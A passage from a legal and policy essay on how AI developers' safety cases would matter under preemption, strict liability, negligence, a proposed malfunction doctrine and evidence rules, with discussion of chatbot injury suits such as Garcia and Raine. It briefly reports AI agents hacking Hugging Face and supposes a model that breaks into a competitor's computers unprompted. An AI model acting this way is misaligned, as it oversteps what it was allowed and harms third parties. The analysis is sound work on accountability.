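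The Court relied on a 1976 statute that bars states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure. A jury that found the design defective would in effect have imposed a different requirement, so the statute barred the claim.

Medtronic earned this protection by taking its device through FDA review. An applicant must send the FDA full reports of every known study of the device's safety and effectiveness, descriptions of its components and manufacturing methods, and its proposed label. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The agency can refuse approval, attach conditions or withdraw approval later, and the maker must report new studies and injuries. Such an application is close to a safety case, because the maker must give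 reasonable assurance that the device is safe for a stated use, and a skeptical expert reads the evidence before the device goes on sale.

Most devices reach the market by an easier procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review took about 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed patients to bring state claims over a device cleared this way, because the FDA had not really examined whether it was safe. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices by the easier procedure and approved 32 by the demanding one. Strong protection was therefore rare and came only after a deep review.

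The protection has a limit that an AI statute could copy. Patients can still sue a device maker that broke the federal requirements, for example by departing from the approved design, as long as the state claim only parallels those requirements. Under a similar rule, a developer whose safety case promised quarterly tests would lose its protection for harm that resulted from skipping them.

*Riegel* also supports the fear of frozen practice, because a maker may not change an approved device in a way that affects safety without the FDA's permission. That is tolerable for a catheter, but frontier developers change their models far more often, and some of the changes are urgent repairs. The FDA handles smaller changes through supplements to an existing approval. These can create the opposite problem, because an approval that began with an earlier product can block claims about a later one. Medtronic's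 Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market through such a supplement. Some of the wires fractured, and Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007. Many patients sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because of *Riegel*.

As with Ohio, there seems to be no published estimate of how the *Riegel* decision affected device safety. Such an estimate would be hard to make because devices that go through the demanding review are riskier to begin with, so comparing their injury rates with those of other devices would mix the effect of the decision with that difference in risk.

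The two device cases tied greater legal protection to more thorough review, while the AI proposals do the reverse. Aguirre requires the most, an agency-approved argument that the system is safe, but offers the developer only a return to ordinary negligence. SB 3444 would have given immunity for critical harms without requiring even the 20 hours of review that the Court found insufficient in *Lohr*. Ball's scheme could fall anywhere between these two, depending on how many hours a certifier spends and how willing it is to refuse a customer.

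## Liability that does not depend on safety documents

Strict liability removes the main legal use of a safety case, which is to help prove that the developer was careful. Several scholars and advocacy groups want strict liability for at least the worst harms from frontier AI. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let some plaintiffs reach a jury without finding flaws in the developer's documents. Other critics think lawsuits of any kind should not be the main tool.

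### Weil's argument for strict liability

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, written by the law professor Weil in early 2024, summarizes a law review article on the subject. The argument starts from the requirement that a plaintiff in a negligence suit name a reasonable step that the developer skipped and that would have prevented her injury. Under current law, as Weil reads it, not building the model doesn't count as such a step.

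Nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. A developer could take every known precaution, and some risk would remain. If that risk leads to an accident, the plaintiff can't point to a precaution the developer skipped, so she bears the loss herself. The developer also has little financial reason to look for better precautions, since a court won't find it negligent for lacking something nobody has invented.

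Strict liability would give a developer a reason to fund safety research even after it has taken every known precaution. Suppose its model still has a 1 percent chance of causing 500 million dollars of damage, and a 2 million dollar research project would halve that chance. Funding the project would cut a strictly liable developer's expected damages by 2.5 million dollars, but would save no damages for a developer liable only for negligence.

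Courts could adopt this rule by treating the training and release of such models as abnormally dangerous. To qualify, the activity would have to be uncommon and create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, made a similar proposal after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Porcaro likes that judges and juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. But the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, so a court would have to extend it to cover stolen data.

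Some disasters would be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, and after the worst of them nobody could sue. Weil proposes making developers pay for these disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller accidents caused by the same dangers. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes the accidents that would lead to such suits as "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

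For example, suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 5 trillion dollar catastrophe, and a 5 percent chance of causing a much smaller accident first. To make the developer face the whole expected cost of the catastrophe, the court in the smaller case would have to set punitive damages, in billions of dollars, at

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 5{,}000}{0.05} = 10$$

If the smaller accident did 100 million dollars of damage, the punitive award would be a hundred times the compensation. American courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that hasn't happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules. Such large awards might be unconstitutional even if a legislature authorized them, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards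 of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

The scheme also depends on small accidents happening first. In comments on the summary, Weil concedes that it would work poorly if such accidents were rare, or if executives expected them to be. It could also tempt developers to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced that risk.

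### Weil's criticism of SB 1047

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, welcomed the spring version of the bill but thought it should lead developers to ask how to make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check". Under the bill, a developer would face penalties only if the Attorney General proved that it had failed to take the precautions the statute required. The bill excused reasonable mistakes about hazardous capabilities. If a developer had followed a safety plan that failed, the Attorney General would have to show that the plan had never provided reasonable assurance, which is extremely difficult when nobody has thought of a better plan.

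Weil also objected to basing penalties on training cost, which is easy to measure but may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. And the bill lacked an insurance requirement, which would have forced reckless developers to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover them before release.

Later amendments took SB 1047 further from Weil's position by making reasonable care the standard and the developer's protocol part of the test.

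### The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a strict liability bill for state legislatures, alongside the product liability bill by Tsalidis. The act would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be liable, even if they were not at fault, for "catastrophic harm", defined as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

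The bill would cover the blackout that the gang caused using the hypothetical developer Marlow's model, because the gang disrupted a power grid. The man on the ventilator could sue without proving carelessness or a defect. Marlow's protocol, its skipped round of tests and its engineer's memo would not affect whether it had to compensate him. If the gang had destroyed $700 million worth of ordinary warehouses, the bill would not apply. The owners would have to sue for negligence or product liability, where the same documents could decide the case.

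A victim could collect full damages from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the harm, including the company that trained the original model and one that later enhanced it. Businesses that only use or resell the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay the damages.

The institute's main practical reason, given in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that "victims can't prove what they can't see", since a few companies make the relevant choices internally. This overstates the problem in American courts, where discovery would probably uncover Marlow's memo. Still, discovery is expensive, and the victims would need an expert to explain what they found.

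The bill has no equivalent of the safe harbor that Aguirre, the institute's head, proposed in 2025, so no safety case, however good, would return a frontier developer to the ordinary negligence standard. A developer could argue that its model was too weak to fall under the bill, but that argument would rarely succeed after a catastrophe.

Safety documents could still matter for published weights. The bill's special rule for published weights covers "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, and a safety case that had described the attack that caused the harm would help prove that the harm was foreseeable. A court would have to decide whether this rule limits the bill's general rule, which doesn't mention foreseeability.

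### The Center for AI Policy's exception for honest error

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a broader federal law in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A new agency would have issued permits for the hardware, training, weights and deployment of the most worrying systems. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the bill's liability section combined a duty of care with strict liability and possible punitive damages. Both victims and the government could sue. A developer could not defend itself on the grounds that its model was open source or that the model's misaligned behavior was unforeseeable.

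The act made an exception for "bona fide error", roughly an honest mistake. American debt collection law has a similar exception: a collector is not liable for an unintentional violation if it maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid the error. If courts read the AI act the same way, a developer would have to prove that it had such procedures, and its safety documents would again be central to the case. A broader exception would bring the rule closer to negligence with the burden of proof on the developer.

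The act also relied heavily on documents submitted before release. The agency would have judged applicants for a deployment permit partly on evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" and on plans for monitoring it and shutting it down. So it would have reviewed something close to a safety case, regardless of how a court later treated it. The act's successor, described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on independent private audits.

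A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S0358, would have courts judge the model's conduct. Kevin Frazier, a critic of such bills, writes in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a careful developer could still owe damages to an injured non-user if the model did something that would be negligent or intentionally wrongful in a human. The bill offers a defense if the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. If a model missed a tumor that a competent radiologist would also have missed, the developer would not be liable, even if it had never written a safety case.

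### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law, because courts can find that releasing a product at all was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that released a model despite a large risk it could not reduce would have a weak defense and might face punitive damages.

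Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions, and they already use safety documents to defend negligence suits. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, OpenAI cited its testing and its published safety scorecard.

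Ramakrishnan's other argument is about innovation. Weil argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. Ramakrishnan answers that developers receive only part of the value they create but would have to pay for all of the harm.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A million answers are worth $1 million to users and earn the developer $100,000, but lead to $300,000 of harm because a few people use them to hurt themselves. Society gains from the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $200,000 and will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the model keep answering as long as doing so is reasonable.

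Weil has proposed subsidizing beneficial AI as the remedy. A general grant wouldn't affect whether a developer lets its model answer dosage questions, because the developer would receive the money either way. The government would have to subsidize particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts it could administer such a program.

This objection is strongest against strict liability for everyday harms. The Future of Life Institute's thresholds seem to avoid it, but the bill counts deaths from all of a developer's models over any twelve months. A popular chatbot that answers medical questions could reach 100 deaths without any major accident. A threshold that counted only deaths from one event would serve the bill's purpose better.

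Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities is also difficult, because some capabilities have both harmful and protective uses. A model that can attack a power grid unaided is plainly dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that the two differ only in degree of risk, which a court would have to weigh much as it would under negligence. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would decide case by case, according to the nature of the remaining risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails that test because the remaining risk is a market fall, which advisers can't control and which hits everyone at once.

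### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights can help security teams, independent researchers and smaller companies as well as criminals. Once many models have the same dangerous abilities, one more may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan therefore objects to a rule that ignores such benefits. Weil accepted that SB 1047 might substantially inhibit open-source development, but thought the danger justified this. Weil would have developers restrict access to a model unless they can be confident that it can't cause enormous damage in the wrong hands.

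Strict liability could also encourage developers to publish model weights, a riskier form of release that it is supposed to discourage. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that connect the model to an attack, but if the weights are published, victims may be unable to prove which model the attackers used. Negligence has the same weakness, but it lets a jury hold the riskier release against the developer. Strict liability doesn't allow for this, and the institute's five-year rule doesn't help a victim who can't identify the model.

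### When the developer can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a larger catastrophe may cost it no more than a smaller one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence addresses this problem better than strict liability, and gives the example of a developer with 5 billion dollars in assets whose model might cause 200 billion dollars of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. For each set, the table shows its cost plus the developer's own expected loss, in millions of dollars, assuming a court always recognizes when the developer has met the standard of care.

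| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence if courts require advanced measures | Total under negligence if courts require comprehensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The developer chooses the basic measures under strict liability. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced measures if courts require those and no more, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. If courts require the comprehensive measures, the developer does better on these figures to choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures too. The comprehensive measures are the best for society because they prevent far more expected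 harm than they cost.

Weil's insurance requirement could change the result. If the law required $50 billion of cover and premiums matched the risk, the totals under strict liability would be $560 million, $325 million and $255 million, and the developer would choose the comprehensive measures. But insurers may not be willing to sell that much cover, and Weil accepts that there is a limit.

In the same example, a safety case that convincingly proves the developer adopted the advanced measures saves it 25 million dollars in expected losses where courts require those measures, but nothing under strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that under strict liability a company's lawyers would lose one of their best arguments for following good safety practice, leaving more decisions to executives and engineers who may worry less about the danger.

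### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would still make negligence easier to prove when a model behaves egregiously. Suppose a business uses Marlow's model to manage its stock, and the model, without being asked, breaks into a competitor's computers and switches off its refrigerators. The competitor would usually need evidence of what Marlow did wrong in training, testing or supervising the model under ordinary negligence law. The proposed *malfunction doctrine* would let it reach the jury by proving that the model's egregious behavior caused the damage.

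The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that usually results from it. Product liability has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction for AI:

- the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it;
- it violates clear expectations of safety;
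- it violates the developer's own specific intentions for its behavior.

A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him would qualify. A medical model that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, because even a carefully built model will sometimes be wrong. The doctrine also fits Marlow's blackout less well, because the model was following a criminal's instructions. Ramakrishnan treats misuse as a harder problem, for which courts may need to limit liability.

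Such a rule gives a safety case less weight because the plaintiff's claim can survive without rebutting it. Marlow could no longer end the suit early by arguing that the competitor had found no expert to criticize Marlow's testing. Independent experts may be hard to find, since many people who test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access. Plaintiffs who don't have to pay for an expert should also be able to get larger settlements.

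Marlow could still show the jury its safety case, and the jury could find that it had been careful. Under the stronger version, in which Marlow has to prove its care, the safety case matters more because a developer with no convincing record would lose. The safety case may also hurt Marlow, because if Marlow promises in it that the model will never access another company's systems, the competitor can use that promise to prove a malfunction.

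The doctrine removes only the need for further evidence of carelessness. If a model defrauds someone without causing physical harm, negligence law may impose no duty on the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a new duty to take care against releasing models that commit fraud or similar wrongs.

### What a safety case is still good for

Even a strictly liable developer has reasons to write a safety case. Under current law, punitive damages depend largely on how badly the defendant behaved. A candid safety case with sensible precautions would help show that a developer wasn't reckless, while Marlow's memo would suggest that the developer knowingly left a danger in place. Under Weil's scheme, the safety case could also affect the size of the award. If the court accepted its estimate that the chance of the 5 trillion dollar catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000,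 the punitive damages would fall from 10 billion dollars to 1 billion.

Insurers would want to read the safety case too. If an insurer concludes from it that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, the expected payout falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the premium should fall too. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, records of what each company changed would also help developers divide the damages among themselves.

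When liability does not depend on safety documents, the most important remaining use of a safety case is to help the developer decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or wait. A developer that will have to pay for accidents needs to know whether its model is safe, so a safety case that reveals the model's risks is more useful to it than a reassuring one. This benefit is weaker for disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer, because it would not expect to pay for all of the harm.

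### The case for regulation over lawsuits

Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that relying heavily on tort law is premature while society's expectations of AI are still forming. He wants Congress to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which he says would burden small developers, since they can't afford large compliance teams. He also argues that an emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre", meaning paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Weil (2025) warns in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules could leave a regulatory vacuum.

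A plaintiff may also be unable to prove that even a clear failing, such as Marlow's skipped round of tests, caused the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often demand less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a Navy hospital prescribed an overdose of a drug. The court upheld the finding that the overdose caused the disease, partly on the ground that excessive doses are wrongful because they make such harm more likely. A poor safety record could therefore help a plaintiff prove causation as well as carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to connect the injury to a particular failing but must still prove that the model caused it.

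Lawsuits are also slow, and a court can't set a rule until a case reaches it. Weil acknowledges that if AI advances very suddenly, early cases won't finish in time to influence developers, and therefore prefers legislation that makes the liability clear beforehand. Such legislation would change incentives sooner, but it wouldn't let anyone stop a particular release.

Ramakrishnan concludes that even improved negligence law needs regulation alongside it. Liability can discourage developers from investigating their own risks, and it can't adequately deter harms that would bankrupt them. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may even become more reckless and rush ahead with a more powerful model, since it has little left to lose.

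In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan called for laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work before anyone is harmed. Legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that lose a tort suit and had not hired credible outside evaluators, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan considers such penalties worth studying but doubts they could replace regulation.

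## Whether courts could assess a safety case

Unless a developer is immune or strictly liable, a judge or jury has to decide whether its precautions were good enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that judges and juries arguably lack the technical expertise to do this. How much expertise they need depends on how each side uses the safety case at trial.

### Getting the document before a jury

Suppose the man injured in the blackout sues Marlow, the hypothetical developer, for negligence in federal court. Marlow had argued in a safety case that its model was too weak to help anyone shut down a power grid. The man's lawyers obtained the safety case in discovery, and no legal privilege protects it.

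The main obstacle to showing a safety case to the jury is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), a jury evaluates a witness's perception, memory and narration. Lawyers can test all three through cross-examination, which isn't possible with a document such as a safety case.

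The injured man can easily avoid this obstacle because, under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. He doesn't have to show that the safety case is reliable or that the people who wrote it had firsthand knowledge. The rule also covers what employees say about their work while they hold the job, so he can use the engineer's memo about hacking tools too. If Marlow adopted an outside tester's findings, the man can also use those.

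Marlow can't use that rule for its own document. To have the jury accept the safety case as true, it needs an exception, usually Rule 803(6), for business records. Marlow has to show that someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, that it kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and that making such records was its regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way Marlow prepared it indicates "a lack of trustworthiness", as reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*.

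The Supreme Court limited the business records exception in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a collision at a railroad crossing, the train's engineer gave the railroad a statement and died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a business record, but the Court excluded it because such reports were useful mainly for litigation and not for running trains. Casebriefs' *Palmer v. Hoffman* summarizes the rule as excluding accident reports prepared for litigation, even if a company produces them routinely.

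Marlow's safety case would probably pass this test if managers had used it to decide whether to release the model, but would probably fail if lawyers had commissioned it after that decision. A new safety case written after the blackout would resemble the engineer's statement. The injured man could still offer that later document against Marlow. Rule 407 would stop him from proving Marlow's carelessness with a safeguard it added after the blackout, but many federal courts don't apply that rule to a company's analysis of what went wrong.

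A safety case also contains other people's statements, such as a contractor's test report or a survey of security experts. If Marlow offers the document to prove that its contents are true, it needs a hearsay exception for each of these statements or must call the people who made them as witnesses.

It would be easier for Marlow to offer the safety case only to show what its managers had read and believed when they released the model. That use isn't hearsay, and it is relevant to whether the managers acted reasonably. The judge would tell jurors not to treat the document as proof that the model was safe, but they may find that instruction hard to follow.

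Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. The federal exception for business records expressly covers opinions, but California's covers records of an "act, condition, or event", and courts there have refused to extend it to conclusions that depend on an expert's reasoning. Marlow could probably use the exception for its test scores, but it would need a live witness to show that those scores meant the model was safe enough.

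### What a judge can keep from the jury

An expert who testifies about a safety case in federal court must satisfy Rule 702. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably.

In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check an expert's method before the jury hears the expert's conclusions. A judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

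Suppose Marlow's expert testifies that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below one in ten million. The expert extrapolated from hacking exercises to real attacks, and nobody knows how often that extrapolation fails. A judge could exclude the figure because, in the words of another Supreme Court case, there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The same objection would apply if the injured man's expert put the chance at one in ten thousand. Both experts could still testify about narrower matters, such as whether Marlow's competitors tested their models with tools attached.

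Excluding both figures would hurt the injured man more, because he has the burden of proof. The families in *Daubert* also had that burden, and they eventually lost because an appeals court found that their experts' evidence did not meet the new standard. In a young field, strict screening can protect a developer because nobody, including the developer, has studied the risk properly. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would reduce this problem for egregious failures by letting the plaintiff reach the jury without an expert.

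A judge can't exclude an expert simply for being less convincing than the other side's expert. If both use acceptable methods, the jury chooses between them. Rule 702 also doesn't let a judge screen the safety case itself when the injured man offers it as Marlow's own statement. The judge could exclude it only on other grounds, for example because the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

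Courts in some states, including New York, instead ask whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the expert's method. Lawyers would first have to argue about which community is relevant to a frontier safety case, because safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how to write one.

### One safeguard at two probabilities

Take the limit that Buhl and colleagues used for their imaginary model, a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Value each life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. If exactly 1,000 people would die, the expected loss in dollars per year is

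$$P \times L = 10^{-7} \times 1{,}000 \times 13{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}300$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $400,000 a year and would halve the risk. It prevents $650 of expected harm, so Hand's formula doesn't require it. But if the true risk is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $1.3 million a year. The same safeguard then prevents $650,000 of expected harm, and the developer is negligent if it doesn't adopt it.

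The answer changes where the cost of the safeguard equals half the expected loss:

$$P = \frac{400{,}000}{0.5 \times 1{,}000 \times 13{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00006$$

That is about one in 16,000 a year. The plaintiff's expert has to persuade the jury that the risk was above this level, although nobody has measured it. If a system runs for $n$ years without a catastrophe, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability is below about $3/n$. Showing from experience that the risk is below one in 16,000 would take nearly 49,000 years of operation, and developers replace frontier models within months. A figure of one in ten million can therefore only come from the argument in the safety case, and it is no more reliable than that argument.

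Even small doubts about the argument matter. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure that Marlow's safety case is right and that the risk is one in ten million. The reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-4}$$

or one in ten thousand, so a company that shared the reviewer's doubts should buy the safeguard. A civil jury, however, decides most facts by asking what is more likely than not. If jurors ask only whether the safety case was probably right, they will clear Marlow. If they ask what a careful company would do with a 10 percent doubt about its own argument, they won't. The second question fits negligence better, but a standard jury instruction wouldn't explain the difference.

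At trial, the jury also knows that the disaster happened. Suppose that before release, experts would have given a 99 percent chance that the risk was one in ten million and a 1 percent chance that it was one in ten thousand. Once 1,000 people have died, the higher figure is about ten times as likely to be right as the lower one. Jurors can reasonably conclude that the safety case was wrong, but they still have to decide whether Marlow should have known that before release.

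People find it hard to judge a precaution without being influenced by what happened later. In a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the participants deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify a precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened judged it negligent to have skipped the same precaution. This hindsight bias works against developers. Strict screening of experts works in their favor, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

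Few juries would do this arithmetic, since judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors can reach a verdict without numbers, but the same unmeasured probability still affects it, because they judge that probability by which expert sounds more trustworthy.

### How well reviewers judge safety cases

Outside the courts, there is little evidence that reviewing safety cases works. Buhl and colleagues report "little empirical evidence" that safety cases are effective, and note that the nature of the risks makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners think safety cases work, and safety cases are a recognized best practice in Britain. This is weak support, since many of those practitioners write or review safety cases for a living. Critics in the same field say safety cases create false confidence, because an adequate one is very difficult to write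 and review.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot air duct, which probably caused the fire.

The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that BAE had left many of the listed hazards open or unclassified.

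The Nimrod case supports both sides of the debate about whether courts could assess a safety case. Professional reviewers missed serious faults before the accident, but Haddon-Cave, a lawyer without an engineering background, found them afterwards. A jury could understand many of these faults, such as unfinished entries in a list of hazards. However, with nearly two years, expert help and the wreckage of one aircraft to explain, Haddon-Cave had more to work with than most juries do.

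Reviewers don't agree on what a good safety case for frontier AI looks like. Feakins and colleagues fault AI researchers for leaving out much of the safety engineers' method. In one of their examples, a published argument about hacking cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. A lawyer could expose that gap in cross-examination without knowing how a language model works. Marlow's lawyers could face a similar question about why exercises without tools show anything about attackers who have them.

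Other disagreements would be harder for a jury to settle. Some AI researchers have proposed turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, but Feakins and colleagues think this removes the flexibility that justifies using safety cases. Some have proposed pairing a safety case with a "risk case" that argues the opposite. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defense ministry reviewed and rejected this idea. UK government researchers have implied that arguments about a developer's organization and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think those arguments could matter more as systems become more capable, because a dangerous and opaque system needs a careful organization around it.

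The critique covers research papers and templates, most of them illustrations that no company used to justify a release. Developers' internal safety cases may be better or worse. The critique is still useful to litigators on either side because it shows that one qualified expert can reject a safety case that follows the leading AI templates and another can defend it.

### Medical, aviation and drug cases

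Courts already decide whether surgeons operated competently, why aircraft crashed and whether drugs caused birth defects. Jurors in those cases start out knowing little about the technical subject, and lawyers and experts teach them what they need. Few people think jurors' lack of expertise is a reason to stop injured patients from suing. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts can likewise rely on industry standards and expert testimony in AI cases.

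Juries have also judged software that uses machine learning. In August 2025, after hearing technical experts from both sides, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a crash that killed a young woman. The driver had switched on the car's driver-assistance system and dropped his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle she was standing near. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages.

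Jurors in malpractice, drug and air crash cases depend on institutions that frontier AI mostly lacks. In a malpractice trial, the jury usually compares what the doctor did with what the medical profession accepts. Drug companies have run controlled trials on thousands of patients. A federal safety board investigates air crashes, and its investigators' factual reports can be used in a damages suit, although the board's conclusions about the cause can't. Ramakrishnan cites Sharma and Choi, who propose judging AI developers much as courts judge doctors. That would require a profession with settled practices, and the dispute over safety cases suggests that AI developers don't yet have them.

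A trial has one advantage over a review before release. A regulator has to assess the whole safety case, including every way the model might cause harm, but after an accident a jury can concentrate on the part of the argument that failed. In the Marlow case, the injured man has to show that Marlow tested the model without tools, that an engineer warned managers about this, and that the managers rejected a precaution that was worth its cost by their own figures. A jury can assess these claims without an estimate of the model's total risk.

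Cases are harder to decide when a developer's records look good. If Marlow had tested with tools, answered the engineer's memo and still suffered an attack that nobody on its staff had imagined, the jury would have to decide whether a better developer would have foreseen it. That depends on the quality of the technical argument, which even experts can't yet judge consistently. Courts therefore seem able to tell from a developer's own files that it was careless, but much less able to confirm that it took enough care.

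### Garcia, Raine and the suits that followed

The first wave of injury suits against AI companies has produced few rulings on these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a boy's attachment to a role-playing chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 on which claims could proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that several tort claims survived, including wrongful death, but that the judge dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

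The judge also treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). A California judge in the social media cases had earlier concluded that platforms such as Instagram were not products, but let negligence claims proceed.

At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't test the company's evidence about safety. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as an early sign that plaintiffs with egregious facts can reach a jury. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more skeptical and suggests that such early wins may offer false hope. *Garcia* won't show which of them is right, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases.

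*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, comes closer to a dispute about a safety case, because OpenAI's defense relies partly on its testing. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company rushed its testing and that it tested the model on single questions, although their son had long conversations with it. The second allegation is similar to the objection to Marlow's exercises without tools, that the tests didn't resemble the use that caused the harm.

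No jury has considered that objection yet. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with similar suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defense lawyers while the request was pending, points out that coordination doesn't address the merits.

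In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, writing that federal courts often hear disputes over negligence and product liability, "especially about new technology", as quoted by Hagens Berman, a plaintiffs' law firm. Seeborg was deciding which court should hear the case, so his remark is not evidence of how well a court would judge a developer's tests.

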